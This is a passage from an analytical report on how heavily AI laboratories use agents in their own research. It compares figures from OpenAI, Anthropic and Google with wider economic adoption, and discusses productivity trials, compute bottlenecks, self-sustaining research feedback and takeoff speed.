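Data entry is at least as easy for AI as most AI research, except that laboratories have less access to real examples of it. Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report found that Claude was proficient in large parts of data entry, and that its success rate fell as tasks became longer. This comparison supports Paleka's explanation, because the ease of the work doesn't explain why AI research would adopt AI before data entry does. But data entry is unusually simple. A school principal settling a dispute between two teachers has no automatic score and cannot try 150 solutions to see which works best.

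The evidence for sudden change in other jobs is weaker. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked workers to evaluate AI on more than 3,000 text-based tasks from across the American economy. They found little sign in over 17,000 evaluations that AI suddenly becomes good at small groups of tasks. This does not refute Paleka, who expects the jump only after laboratories have automated AI research, but it suggests that other work is also changing in the meantime.

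If Paleka is right about the jump, AI would quickly become as good at other jobs as it is at AI research. AI research would then keep its lead only as long as other organisations, like the hospital in the earlier example, were slow to adopt AI.

### Which parts of AI research fit the premise

The experiments and the laboratories' own reports support the premise for some of Epoch AI's phases much better than for others.

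| Phase | Example | Can a computer score it quickly? | Support for the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | Whether to use a new training method on a larger model | Rarely | Weak |
| Design | Proposing a training method | Yes, if people have chosen good benchmarks | Strong with benchmarks, weak without |
| Build | Writing code for an experiment | Usually | Strong |
| Run | Noticing that a training run has gone wrong | Usually | Strong |
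| Analyse | Working out what an experiment means | The numbers, but often not their meaning | Mixed |
| Communicate | Explaining a result to colleagues | Only roughly | Mixed |

The Anthropic study suggests that agents can already design good methods when someone has built a reliable way to score them, even though people often expect new ideas to be the last part of research that AI takes over. Laboratories can therefore use current agents for more of their research by building better benchmarks, but building them takes judgement that agents still lack.

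The premise therefore holds for much of the daily work, but perhaps not for the decisions that set its direction. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much progress at the leading laboratories depends on open-ended questions and how much comes from improving a known score. If most of it comes from improving scores, agents could already do much of the research that matters, even though they cannot yet write a good conference paper.

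## How far ahead the laboratories are

At OpenAI, agents now run for many more hours than the researchers work, and Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. But the two companies publish different measures, and surveys of ordinary firms measure something else. To see how large the lead is, we need a measure that applies to both the laboratories and the rest of the economy.

### Agent hours at OpenAI

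The median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026 but used them every day by mid-August. OpenAI measures this use in "agent-workdays", the total hours that its researchers' agents run divided by eight. In mid-August the research organisation had 3.1 agent-workdays for each workday of human labour. eWeek explains that this equals 24.8 hours of running time per human workday, which is possible because several agents run at once. Before June, the agents had run for fewer hours in total than the people had worked.

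OpenAI published newer figures on 18 November. In October, each researcher had 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times the level in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). We can't compare this directly with the August figure, which is per human workday. If researchers work five days out of seven, 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day is about 8 per human workday. Use therefore grew about 2.6-fold in roughly two months, more than the 1.84-fold that the published figures seem to imply. The October figure also means that, on average, about two agents per researcher were running at any moment.

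By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at busy times, and over a tenth ran at least 16, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The researcher at the 90th percentile used almost ten times as much AI as the median researcher, so a small group accounts for much of the total.

*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, measures this growth by valuing the agents' work at list prices. A year of monthly doubling would multiply use about 4,000 times, and OpenAI would run out of chips long before use grew that much. The median researcher's use rose by 62% between September and October, but part of that rise may be recovery, because OpenAI had stopped running its most advanced models internally for 11 days before 1 October.

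*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents failed at about 75% of the coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. Across all tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to iXBT. OpenAI warns that the rise may not come only from better models, because researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents.

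### Code and research at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that Claude produced more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Merged code has been added to the shared code that a company's systems run on, usually after tests and a review, so the figure leaves out code that Claude wrote and people rejected. It probably also leaves out many of the short programs that researchers write for one experiment and then discard.

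The share of code that Claude writes can differ greatly from the share of work it takes over. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines a day, and Claude adds 400 lines that nobody would otherwise have written, such as extra tests. Claude's share of the code is 80%, but the engineer types as much as before. If Claude instead writes 80 of the engineer's 100 lines, its share is still 80%, but the engineer has much of the day free for something else.

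Google reports that AI writes 75% of its new code. Most of Google's engineers work on products such as search, maps and advertising, so this figure reflects a large software company more than AI research at Google DeepMind. Yet the share is nearly as high as at Anthropic, a company devoted to AI models. This suggests that having AI write much of the code is not unique to AI research.

Anthropic's index of research automation is more direct evidence. In the index, Claude "leads" work that reaches level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, where a person only supervises. The share of work it led rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to Inc. Russia. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so Claude was in effect assessing its own contribution.

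The share of work above a threshold can jump even when the average level of automation rises only moderately. In August, 26% of the work was at level 4 or above and about 90% was at level 3 or above. If the true degree of automation follows a bell curve across tasks, these figures imply an average of about 3.7 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 0.5. If the spread was the same in February, when less than 1% of the work reached level 4, the average then was at most about 2.8. The rise from under 1% to 26% would therefore correspond to an increase of roughly one level on Epoch AI's scale in six months, which is fast but much less dramatic than a 26-fold increase.

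By the same calculation, if Claude rated all the work a quarter of a level too high, the true share in August was about 13%. The rise since February is more reliable than the August share itself, because if Claude rated the work too high in August, it probably did so in February too.

### The AI Security Institute's letter

On 30 November, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a letter to the Prime Minister about AI that helps build AI. According to The Straits Times, AISI wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". Inc. Russia reports from the letter that each OpenAI researcher manages nearly six agent-workdays a day, and that in September the agents cost, at list prices, about twice as much as the researchers' pay, not counting stock.

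The first figure agrees with the 5.7 that OpenAI published twelve days earlier and probably comes from the same data, so it is not independent confirmation. Inc. Russia says the agents' work amounted to about half a workday at the start of the year, whereas Infobae implies that it was at that level in May. The later date fits better with the monthly doubling that Emberson found, because an 11-fold rise from May to October means a doubling about every six weeks, while the same rise from January means one about every two and a half months.

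OpenAI's figures for daily use make the cost ratio plausible. If a researcher's pay without stock is $500,000 a year, or $2,000 per working day, agents that cost twice as much would average $4,000 a day. In September, the median researcher used $1,500 a day and the 90th percentile was about $11,200, judging by Infobae's report that that percentile rose by 105% to $23,000 in October. If the lower half of researchers averaged $500 a day, the next 40% averaged $4,500, and the top tenth averaged $20,000, the overall average would be $4,050.

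AISI depends heavily on companies for its information. Much of the data in the letter comes from developers' own assessments, and companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, according to Inc. Russia. Officials may therefore learn about a change in internal use long after it happens. AISI's *Technical primer*, published the same day, says that AI systems also propose and test ideas in some projects, though people still set the priorities.

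### The rest of the economy

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have recently used AI in any part of their work. The share that said yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. This measure gives a florist with two employees the same weight as a bank with 50,000. Larger firms seem further along. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier.

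Neither survey measures how much of the work AI does. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, a December study of its business customers, gives some evidence. It looks at requests to frontier models, in this case OpenAI's large reasoning models, which people typically use for harder problems. Between 20 April and 22 November, weekly requests per active user rose 3.5-fold for these models and 1.4-fold for all models, so frontier models' share of requests grew about 2.5-fold.

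The study covers people who already use OpenAI's products at work, so they are ahead of the average worker. The number of requests also becomes a poorer measure as agents improve, because the same kind of request that might have produced a paragraph in April might have set an agent to work for three hours in November.

The figures for laboratories and other firms measure different things:

| Figure | Date | What it counts | Breadth or depth? |
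|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Mid-August 2026 | Hours that agents run | Depth |
| OpenAI: 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day | October 2026 | Hours that agents run | Depth |
| Anthropic: over 80% of merged code | May 2026 | Code | Depth, for programming only |
| Anthropic: Claude leads 26% | August 2026 | Research and development work, as rated by Claude | Depth |
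| Google: 75% of new code | 2026 | Code | Depth, for programming only |
| American businesses: 22% | August 2026 | Firms with any recent use | Breadth |
| Firms with over $1 billion in revenue: 40% | August 2026 | Firms that are scaling up agents | Breadth |

Anthropic's 80% is a share of code, while the Census survey's 22% is a share of firms, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show how far ahead the laboratories are. The survey would count Anthropic as one firm that uses AI, the same as a florist who had asked a chatbot for a caption that week. To compare Anthropic with other firms, we would need to know how much of their work AI does. If AI does 5% of the work at each of the 22 firms in every 100 that use it, and all firms are the same size, it does 1.1% of the work overall. If it does half the work at each, it does 11%.

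### AI spending per worker

Spending on AI reflects both how many workers use it and how much they use it. A worker who never uses AI adds nothing to the total, and a researcher with sixteen agents adds a lot. Nobody publishes this total for the whole American economy, but the laboratories' revenue gives a rough idea of its size.

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If it had all come from the roughly 160 million people who work in the United States, that would be about $106 per worker, or $1.63 per working day. Tripling this, as a guess, to include OpenAI and other suppliers gives about $5 a day. The estimate leaves out AI that firms buy as part of other software, but includes Anthropic's sales to foreign customers and for personal use.

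In the middle of the same quarter, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, or about 120 times as much. If a fifth of American workers account for all the spending, each of them uses $25 a day, and the OpenAI researcher uses 24 times that. The gap of 120 is then a factor of 5 for the share of people who use AI, multiplied by a factor of 24 for use per user. On these assumptions, the laboratory's lead comes much more from heavier use than from a larger share of people using AI.

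Researchers are expensive, however, and it makes sense to buy better tools for expensive people. Measuring AI spending as a share of pay accounts for this. An American employer spends about $400 a day on an average worker, including benefits, so $5 of AI a day is about 1.25% of pay. The 200% that Inc. Russia attributes to AISI's letter is 160 times as much. But OpenAI's researchers earn most of their compensation in stock. If the average researcher receives $500,000 in pay and $1.5 million in stock, the agents cost about 50% of the total, or 40 times the average worker's share.

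All these ratios probably overstate the difference in actual use, because outside customers often pay less than list prices. Suppose a software firm buys each programmer a subscription for $200 a month, or about $9.50 per working day. The OpenAI researcher's daily spending in mid-August was 63 times as high. But if the subscription allows the programmer to use $50 of AI a day at list prices, the researcher used only 12 times as much AI. Spending is most misleading for programmers outside the laboratories, who are also the most informative comparison.

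The gap in spending is hard to convert into a number of years. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If American spending on AI kept growing at that rate, it would take nearly two years to rise from 1.25% of pay to 200%. Firms would then be spending twice as much on AI as on their staff, which is hard to imagine for restaurants or schools. A restaurant could use AI for every task AI is good at and still spend a tiny fraction of what a laboratory does. Some of the laboratories' lead may therefore last as long as people do most of the work in other industries.

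### Comparing departments at OpenAI

OpenAI's lawyers and researchers can use much the same tools, and the company does not limit how much AI its staff use. If early access to models were the main reason for heavy use, its lawyers should be using AI almost as heavily as its researchers.

OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* gives the growth in AI use by department from November 2025 to June 2026, measured in tokens produced for the median active user. The table converts each figure into a doubling time and the extra months the department would need, at its own pace, to match the 56-fold growth in Research.

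| Department | Growth in seven months | Doubling time | Extra time to reach 56-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 56-fold | 1.2 months | none |
| Customer Support | 32-fold | 1.4 months | about 1 month |
| Engineering | 27-fold | 1.5 months | about 1.5 months |
| Legal | 13-fold | 1.9 months | about 4 months |

Use grew about four times as much in Research as in Legal. The type of work is a more likely reason than early access, which could easily explain the difference only if researchers get new models well before their colleagues in other departments. A computer can score many of a researcher's experiments, but a lawyer has to read each contract that an agent drafts. Researchers also know the models better and may be more eager to try them.

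Programming explains less of the pattern than one might expect. Engineers write code all day, but their use grew slightly less than customer support staff's and only half as much as researchers'. One possible reason is that many engineers were already heavy users in November, so they had less room to increase their use. Customer support also consists of many short, similar cases, which are easy to hand over to agents once the agents can handle the first few.

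These growth rates do not show how much each department uses AI, and a four-month difference in growth can accompany a very large difference in use. If AI produced 10,000 tokens a day for the median researcher in November and 1,000 for the median lawyer, the June figures would be 560,000 and 13,000, and the researcher's lead would have grown from 10 times to 43 times.

OpenAI's lawyers have adopted the same kind of tool as its researchers, though they use it much less. The company's legal, finance and recruiting staff began relying mostly on Codex rather than a chatbot around April 2026, later than other teams, but they switched much faster. OpenAI says the average lawyer or recruiter there now gets more than 85% of their AI output from Codex.

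OpenAI's lawyers also seem to be well ahead of office workers elsewhere. Their token use grew 13-fold in seven months, whereas outside business users' requests to frontier models grew 3.5-fold in a slightly later period of about the same length. Part of this difference comes from comparing tokens with requests, since a single request to an agent can produce a great many tokens. OpenAI's lawyers presumably do much the same work as other company lawyers, so any real difference probably comes from working at OpenAI, perhaps through early access to models, free use or colleagues who can show them what an agent can do.

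Among businesses outside the laboratories, use of frontier models varies with the type of work, but the differences are fairly small. According to OpenAI, people in technical fields such as engineering and IT use these models more often than people in administration or sales. In research departments, which in most firms do no AI research, the share of messages sent to frontier models is 1.18 times that of the average business user. This figure reflects which models people choose, not how much they use them, so it would not show whether a department runs agents all night.

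The same study tested whether people use AI more when it gets better at their work. For 19 departments, it compared how much GPT-5.6 improved on a benchmark of office tasks with how quickly the department's use of frontier models grew. The correlation was 0.34, so the improvement accounts for about 12% of the variation between departments (0.34² ≈ 0.12). Use tended to grow faster where the model had improved more, but other influences, such as habits, prices and company rules, together matter far more.

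No one has cleanly separated all these causes. The comparison between departments suggests that the type of work and the people who do it gave researchers about four times the growth of lawyers at the same company. The comparison between OpenAI's lawyers and outside users suggests that the employer matters too. Besides early access, OpenAI gives its staff unlimited use and pays a few of them to teach the others. A law firm could do both without training its own model, but it would have to pay OpenAI's prices, while OpenAI pays only for the chips that run the model for its lawyers.

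## Whether heavy use has made AI research faster

If an OpenAI researcher runs sixteen agents overnight, one experiment may finish sooner, but the next model will not necessarily arrive earlier. It will arrive earlier only if individual tasks take less time, researchers get more done as a result, the laboratory as a whole finds more improvements, and those improvements add up to faster AI progress. Some of the gain can disappear at each step.

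*Four views of AI automation* describes four ways to measure automation. The model view measures how much a model can do by itself. The researcher view measures how productive a person is at their main tasks. The laboratory view measures how fast a whole company improves its models, including how it divides its chips and what it trains its models to do. The economy view uses broad measures such as GDP. Paleka prefers the laboratory view because a laboratory can find out what is slowing it down and train its next model to do that work. A faster researcher mostly produces a better model, and only rarely works on speeding up their own future research. When the essay was written in 2025, there were no public studies that took the laboratory view, and most of the evidence is still about single tasks and single people.

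### Individual tasks

A randomised trial assigns AI use by chance, so any difference in speed should come from the AI. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports such a trial of three Google AI features with 96 of the company's engineers. The engineers with AI finished a complex programming task in about 21% less time, although the margin of error was large.

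A trial the next year by researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had the opposite result. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, followed 16 developers through 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

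The slowdown occurred among developers who already knew their code very well and used tools from early 2025, mostly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so it is a poor guide to how fast people work with current agents. The gap between what the developers believed and what happened matters more today, because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. According to METR (2026), the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both margins of error include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, gives an overall speed-up of 6%, with estimates from 5% to 25% depending on the task and the developer.

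METR calls these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they might have had to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to the group without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Other developers worked on something else while running several agents at once, so they could not say how long each task had taken.

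A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves half an hour on eight of them and nine hours on each of the other two, which cuts the total by 22%, from 100 hours to 78. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, METR measures a saving of only 5%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. The refusals show how much developers value AI, but not how much faster it makes them, since the developers in the first trial also thought it was helping.

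METR has also tried a cheaper method, but this one probably overstates the speedup. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven of its own technical staff. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and the researcher compared this with the time the staff spent. By this measure, the staff completed the tasks about 1.5 to 13 times as fast. The researcher believes their true productivity gain was much lower.

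One likely reason is that people give AI work they would otherwise have left undone. In an earlier staff survey by Anthropic, such tasks made up 27% of the work done with Claude. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one kind of error in Anthropic's systems a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But nobody had planned to spend four years on it, so the fixes didn't save Anthropic four years of an engineer's time.

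### Researchers and their teams

Laboratories mostly measure researchers' productivity by asking them. In the earlier survey, Anthropic's staff said they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people in its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects respondents would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work like the 800 fixes.

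Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. It suspects that many respondents did not consider the possible biases carefully, and it cites METR's evidence that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's survey of technical workers in May 2026 found gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

Developers in METR's first trial believed a 119-minute task had taken 80 minutes, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers overestimated by the same factor, their estimated fourfold gain was really about 2.7-fold. Their error may be smaller, however, because the difference between two hours and twenty hours is easier to notice than the difference between 119 minutes and 80.

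Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when Claude could work alone for longer. Given this timing, Claude probably caused much of the increase. But counting lines of code doesn't measure their quality, and Anthropic says that eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025, and about as good by May 2026.

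Extra code also creates work for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but the time their teams spent reviewing changes, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than those gains.

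Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) similarly found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%.

### How slow steps limit the gain

The bottleneck formula, 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*), gives the overall speed-up when AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast. Computer scientists call it Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share becomes 10 times as fast | Overall speed-up if that share takes no time |
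|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

The formula can account for the gap that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found. A 180% rise means 2.8 times as much coding. If coding had become 2.8 times as fast and made up about 36% of the work behind a release, releases would rise by 30%. This is only an illustration, because 180% is their highest figure and more coding activity is not quite the same as faster coding.

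The formula also gives a reason to doubt the fourfold gain at Anthropic. To make a researcher's job go four times as fast, AI would have to speed up 83% of it tenfold. Even in August, five months after the poll, only 26% of Anthropic's research and development had reached the level where a person just supervises. If that 26% went ten times as fast, and the 64% that people still direct closely went twice as fast, the work overall would go about 2.2 times as fast. The two speeds are guesses, but they would have to be much higher to produce a fourfold gain.

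A researcher's attention limits how many projects they can complete, even if they run more agents at once. Suppose a ten-hour project needs two hours of the researcher's attention to choose the question and check the result. If agents do the other eight hours of work, the researcher can start a second project in the meantime. But ten hours of attention is still enough for only five projects, however many agents are running.

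Anthropic's engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, and its staff come up with more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Claude now also checks every proposed change to the code, and Anthropic estimates that such a check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. A laboratory can therefore speed up a bottleneck once it has found one, although someone still has to catch the bugs that Claude misses.

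If the remaining human work is choosing what to study, it may also be the most important work. Anthropic responds that AI rarely advances through sudden insights, that researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and that Claude is good at this. It expects people to spend most of their time on the small part of the work that sets the direction, which it puts at less than 10%. Under Amdahl's law, the maximum speed-up would then be more than tenfold. But this calculation includes only people's time, and experiments also need chips.

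### Computing for experiments

In early 2025, Inference Magazine argued that AI laboratories had enough researchers but too little computing for their experiments. It quoted a researcher on Gemini, Google DeepMind's family of models, who guessed that the programme would move about five times as fast with ten times as much computing. If this is right, agents that do the work of many extra researchers may mostly add to the experiments waiting for chips.

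A simple model shows how this could happen. Let *L* be the amount of research labour, from people and agents together, and *E* the computing for experiments. Both equal 1 today. If research output *Y* is their equally weighted harmonic mean, then

*Y* = 2/(1/*L* + 1/*E*).

If agents triple the labour and computing stays the same, output rises to 2/(1/3 + 1) = 1.5. With unlimited labour, 1/*L* falls to zero and output reaches only 2.

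The harmonic mean has this ceiling because it assumes that labour is a poor replacement for computing. Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. When *σ* is zero, extra labour is useless without extra chips, and the higher *σ* is, the more easily labour can make up for missing chips. With equal weights, the general formula is

*Y* = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*E*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*.

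The harmonic mean is the case where *σ* is 0.5. When *σ* is exactly 1, the formula becomes the geometric mean, √(*LE*).

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 3 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 1.9 | 30 | None |

The value of *σ* makes little difference to output if labour triples, but if labour grows a hundredfold, output may double or grow thirtyfold depending on *σ*. The dispute over *σ* therefore matters more for a laboratory with millions of capable agents than for today's laboratories.

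Economists do not know the value of *σ* for AI research. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model the whole economy with a value below 1. They call production tasks "weak links" because unlimited output of some tasks cannot make up for too little of the others. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate *σ* for AI laboratories from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, but Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The group suggests that laboratories give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and chips. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

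The Gemini researcher's guess of a fivefold gain from ten times the computing doesn't settle the matter either, because what it implies about labour depends on *σ*. If *σ* is 0.5, the guess implies that computing has a weight of 89% instead of half, and even unlimited labour would raise output by only about 12%. If *σ* is 1, it implies that three times the labour would raise output 1.4-fold and a thousand times the labour would raise it eightfold.

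Agents can also get more out of a laboratory's existing chips by making its code run faster or stopping failed experiments early. In a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model, Mythos Preview made a small training program run about 52 times as fast, although the company warns that real training would speed up far less. If agents triple the labour and also save enough chip time for 25% more experiments, output in the harmonic model rises to about 1.8, compared with 1.5 from the extra labour alone.

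### When research feedback sustains itself

AI can speed up research once without causing it to keep accelerating. Research keeps accelerating only if each gain raises research output by more than it raises the difficulty of the next gain. Suppose a laboratory takes 12 months to double the efficiency of its training methods, and each later doubling needs twice as much research as the one before because the easy improvements are gone. If the better model from each doubling raises research output 1.5-fold, the second doubling takes 16 months and the third about 21. If it raises output 2.5-fold, they take 9.6 and 7.7 months.

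Cunningham and colleagues put numbers on this condition. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing needed to train a model to a given level of capability. If the number of human researchers and the amount of computing stay fixed, feedback sustains itself when

(return to research) × (response of research to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1.

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%.

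The group assumes that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes the return to research 1. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Based on past models, doubling efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. Those 4.5 points would have to roughly double research effort to make up for the added difficulty, or raise it by about 15% per point. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

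The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI now makes Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, as they say, each of those points added about 9% to their productivity. The gains in METR's survey would mean only 2% to 4% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain themselves, though they seem to be getting stronger.

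This conclusion depends heavily on uncertain numbers. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency triples each year, but they also list Anson Ho's 2026 estimate of tenfold growth. Ho's figure would raise the return to research from 1 to about 2.1 and lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%. The 9% based on Anthropic's poll would then exceed the threshold, but the 2% to 4% based on METR's survey would not. Research effort may also have grown faster than the group assumes. OpenAI reported that coding agents' share of its research computing grew a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort grew faster than efficiency, each gain took more research, and the threshold is higher than 15%.

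The gain per point may also have risen recently above its 9% average. Suppose the first ten of the 16 points raised productivity 1.5-fold, and the last six raised it from 1.5-fold to fourfold. By the same method, the last six points would have added about 16% each, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. However, a fourfold increase in researchers' productivity would raise research effort less than fourfold, because effort also includes computing.

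Other researchers expect the difficulty to grow. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI calls the process "lossy self-improvement", according to Business Standard. He argues that large models are becoming more complex and that people still have to manage that complexity. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has sped up, but that each unit of it requires more research spending than the last. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, is more optimistic. He compares AI research to mathematics, where AI has recently found many results through persistence, and expects AI to find many overlooked improvements to AI models in the same way.

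Such improvements might speed up progress only for a while. If code uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed by improving it. Some improvements work only in very large models, so a laboratory cannot benefit from them until it has more computing power.

### Has AI progress become faster?

The most direct evidence would be a change in how fast a laboratory's models improve. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. That month, the technology writer Ramez Naam came to a similar view of the whole field. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. The figures used by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that it would have to be only about 1.7 times as strong (15% divided by 9%), assuming the fourfold gain at Anthropic. With the gains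 from METR's survey, it would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times as strong, which is much closer to Naam's estimate.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam relies more on OpenAI's records of real work than on benchmarks. In those records, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's benchmark results or *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of rapid AI progress, would have predicted. Naam argues that benchmarks favour neat tasks that a computer can grade, whereas real research is messier.

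These records are better evidence about real work than a benchmark, but they show what agents can do alone, which Paleka calls the model view. A laboratory can also speed up by giving agents many more short tasks. The measured task length may also understate how much agents have improved if researchers give better agents harder tasks of the same length.

METR has since studied a whole laboratory, Anthropic, which gave METR's staff extensive access. METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, describes the study in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. The finding covers only well-specified tasks, which Naam thinks make AI look better than it is.

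METR was confident that the computing power used for training had not started to grow faster, so it could not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%", in a passage that Noahpinion quotes. If the rate of progress doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI the rate would have been 1.2, so AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

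That is much less than the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported for themselves, as one would expect if limited computing holds them back. In the harmonic model, four times the labour with the same computing gives 1.6 times the output, which is close to METR's figure. The match may be a coincidence, since the poll was seven months earlier and Anthropic has also added a lot of computing.

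Outsiders cannot check the result, because METR used Anthropic's private measure of capability and Anthropic removed much of the data from the public report. Hyperdimensional mentions two sceptics, David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who work for Anthropic's competitors but were speaking for themselves. They objected that the study lacked rigour and that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Ruling out faster growth in training computing does not fully answer the second objection, because a company can also make faster progress by using more computing for experiments.

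METR's finding does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's September finding, because a laboratory can double its pace in October without yet having sustained it. A few days before METR published its study, Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

The study led many forecasters to expect powerful AI sooner. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but complained that they should have made it months earlier, since the laboratories had already described their pace. Paul Christiano, one of those forecasters, now expects very rapid progress very soon. METR estimates that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic has come close to the doubling that Christiano used as a milestone in his debate with Yudkowsky. But his milestone was for the entire field, and nobody has published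 a comparable study of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

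## Whether faster AI research would come before economic growth

Paul Christiano used a doubling of AI research's total output as his milestone for the field. In 2018 he proposed a similar measure for the economy as a test of the speed of *takeoff*, meaning how suddenly advanced AI transforms the world. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a slow takeoff, output should also double in eight years before it doubles in two.

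World output now grows by about 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years. A four-year doubling means growth of 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%. Even a slow takeoff would be faster than any growth on record. The fastest past doubling listed in the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) by Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI and economic growth, took 15 years and ended in 1977. Christiano calls his scenario slow because AI would have a large effect for several years before it had an enormous one, and people could see the earlier effect in growth figures.

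Christiano's definition of slow takeoff does not depend on when AI research speeds up. Laboratories could double their pace in 2026 while world output kept growing at 3% a year until 2030, then doubled over four years and later doubled again in one year. Takeoff would be slow by this definition, even though AI research had sped up before the economy did.

### Why growth may come late

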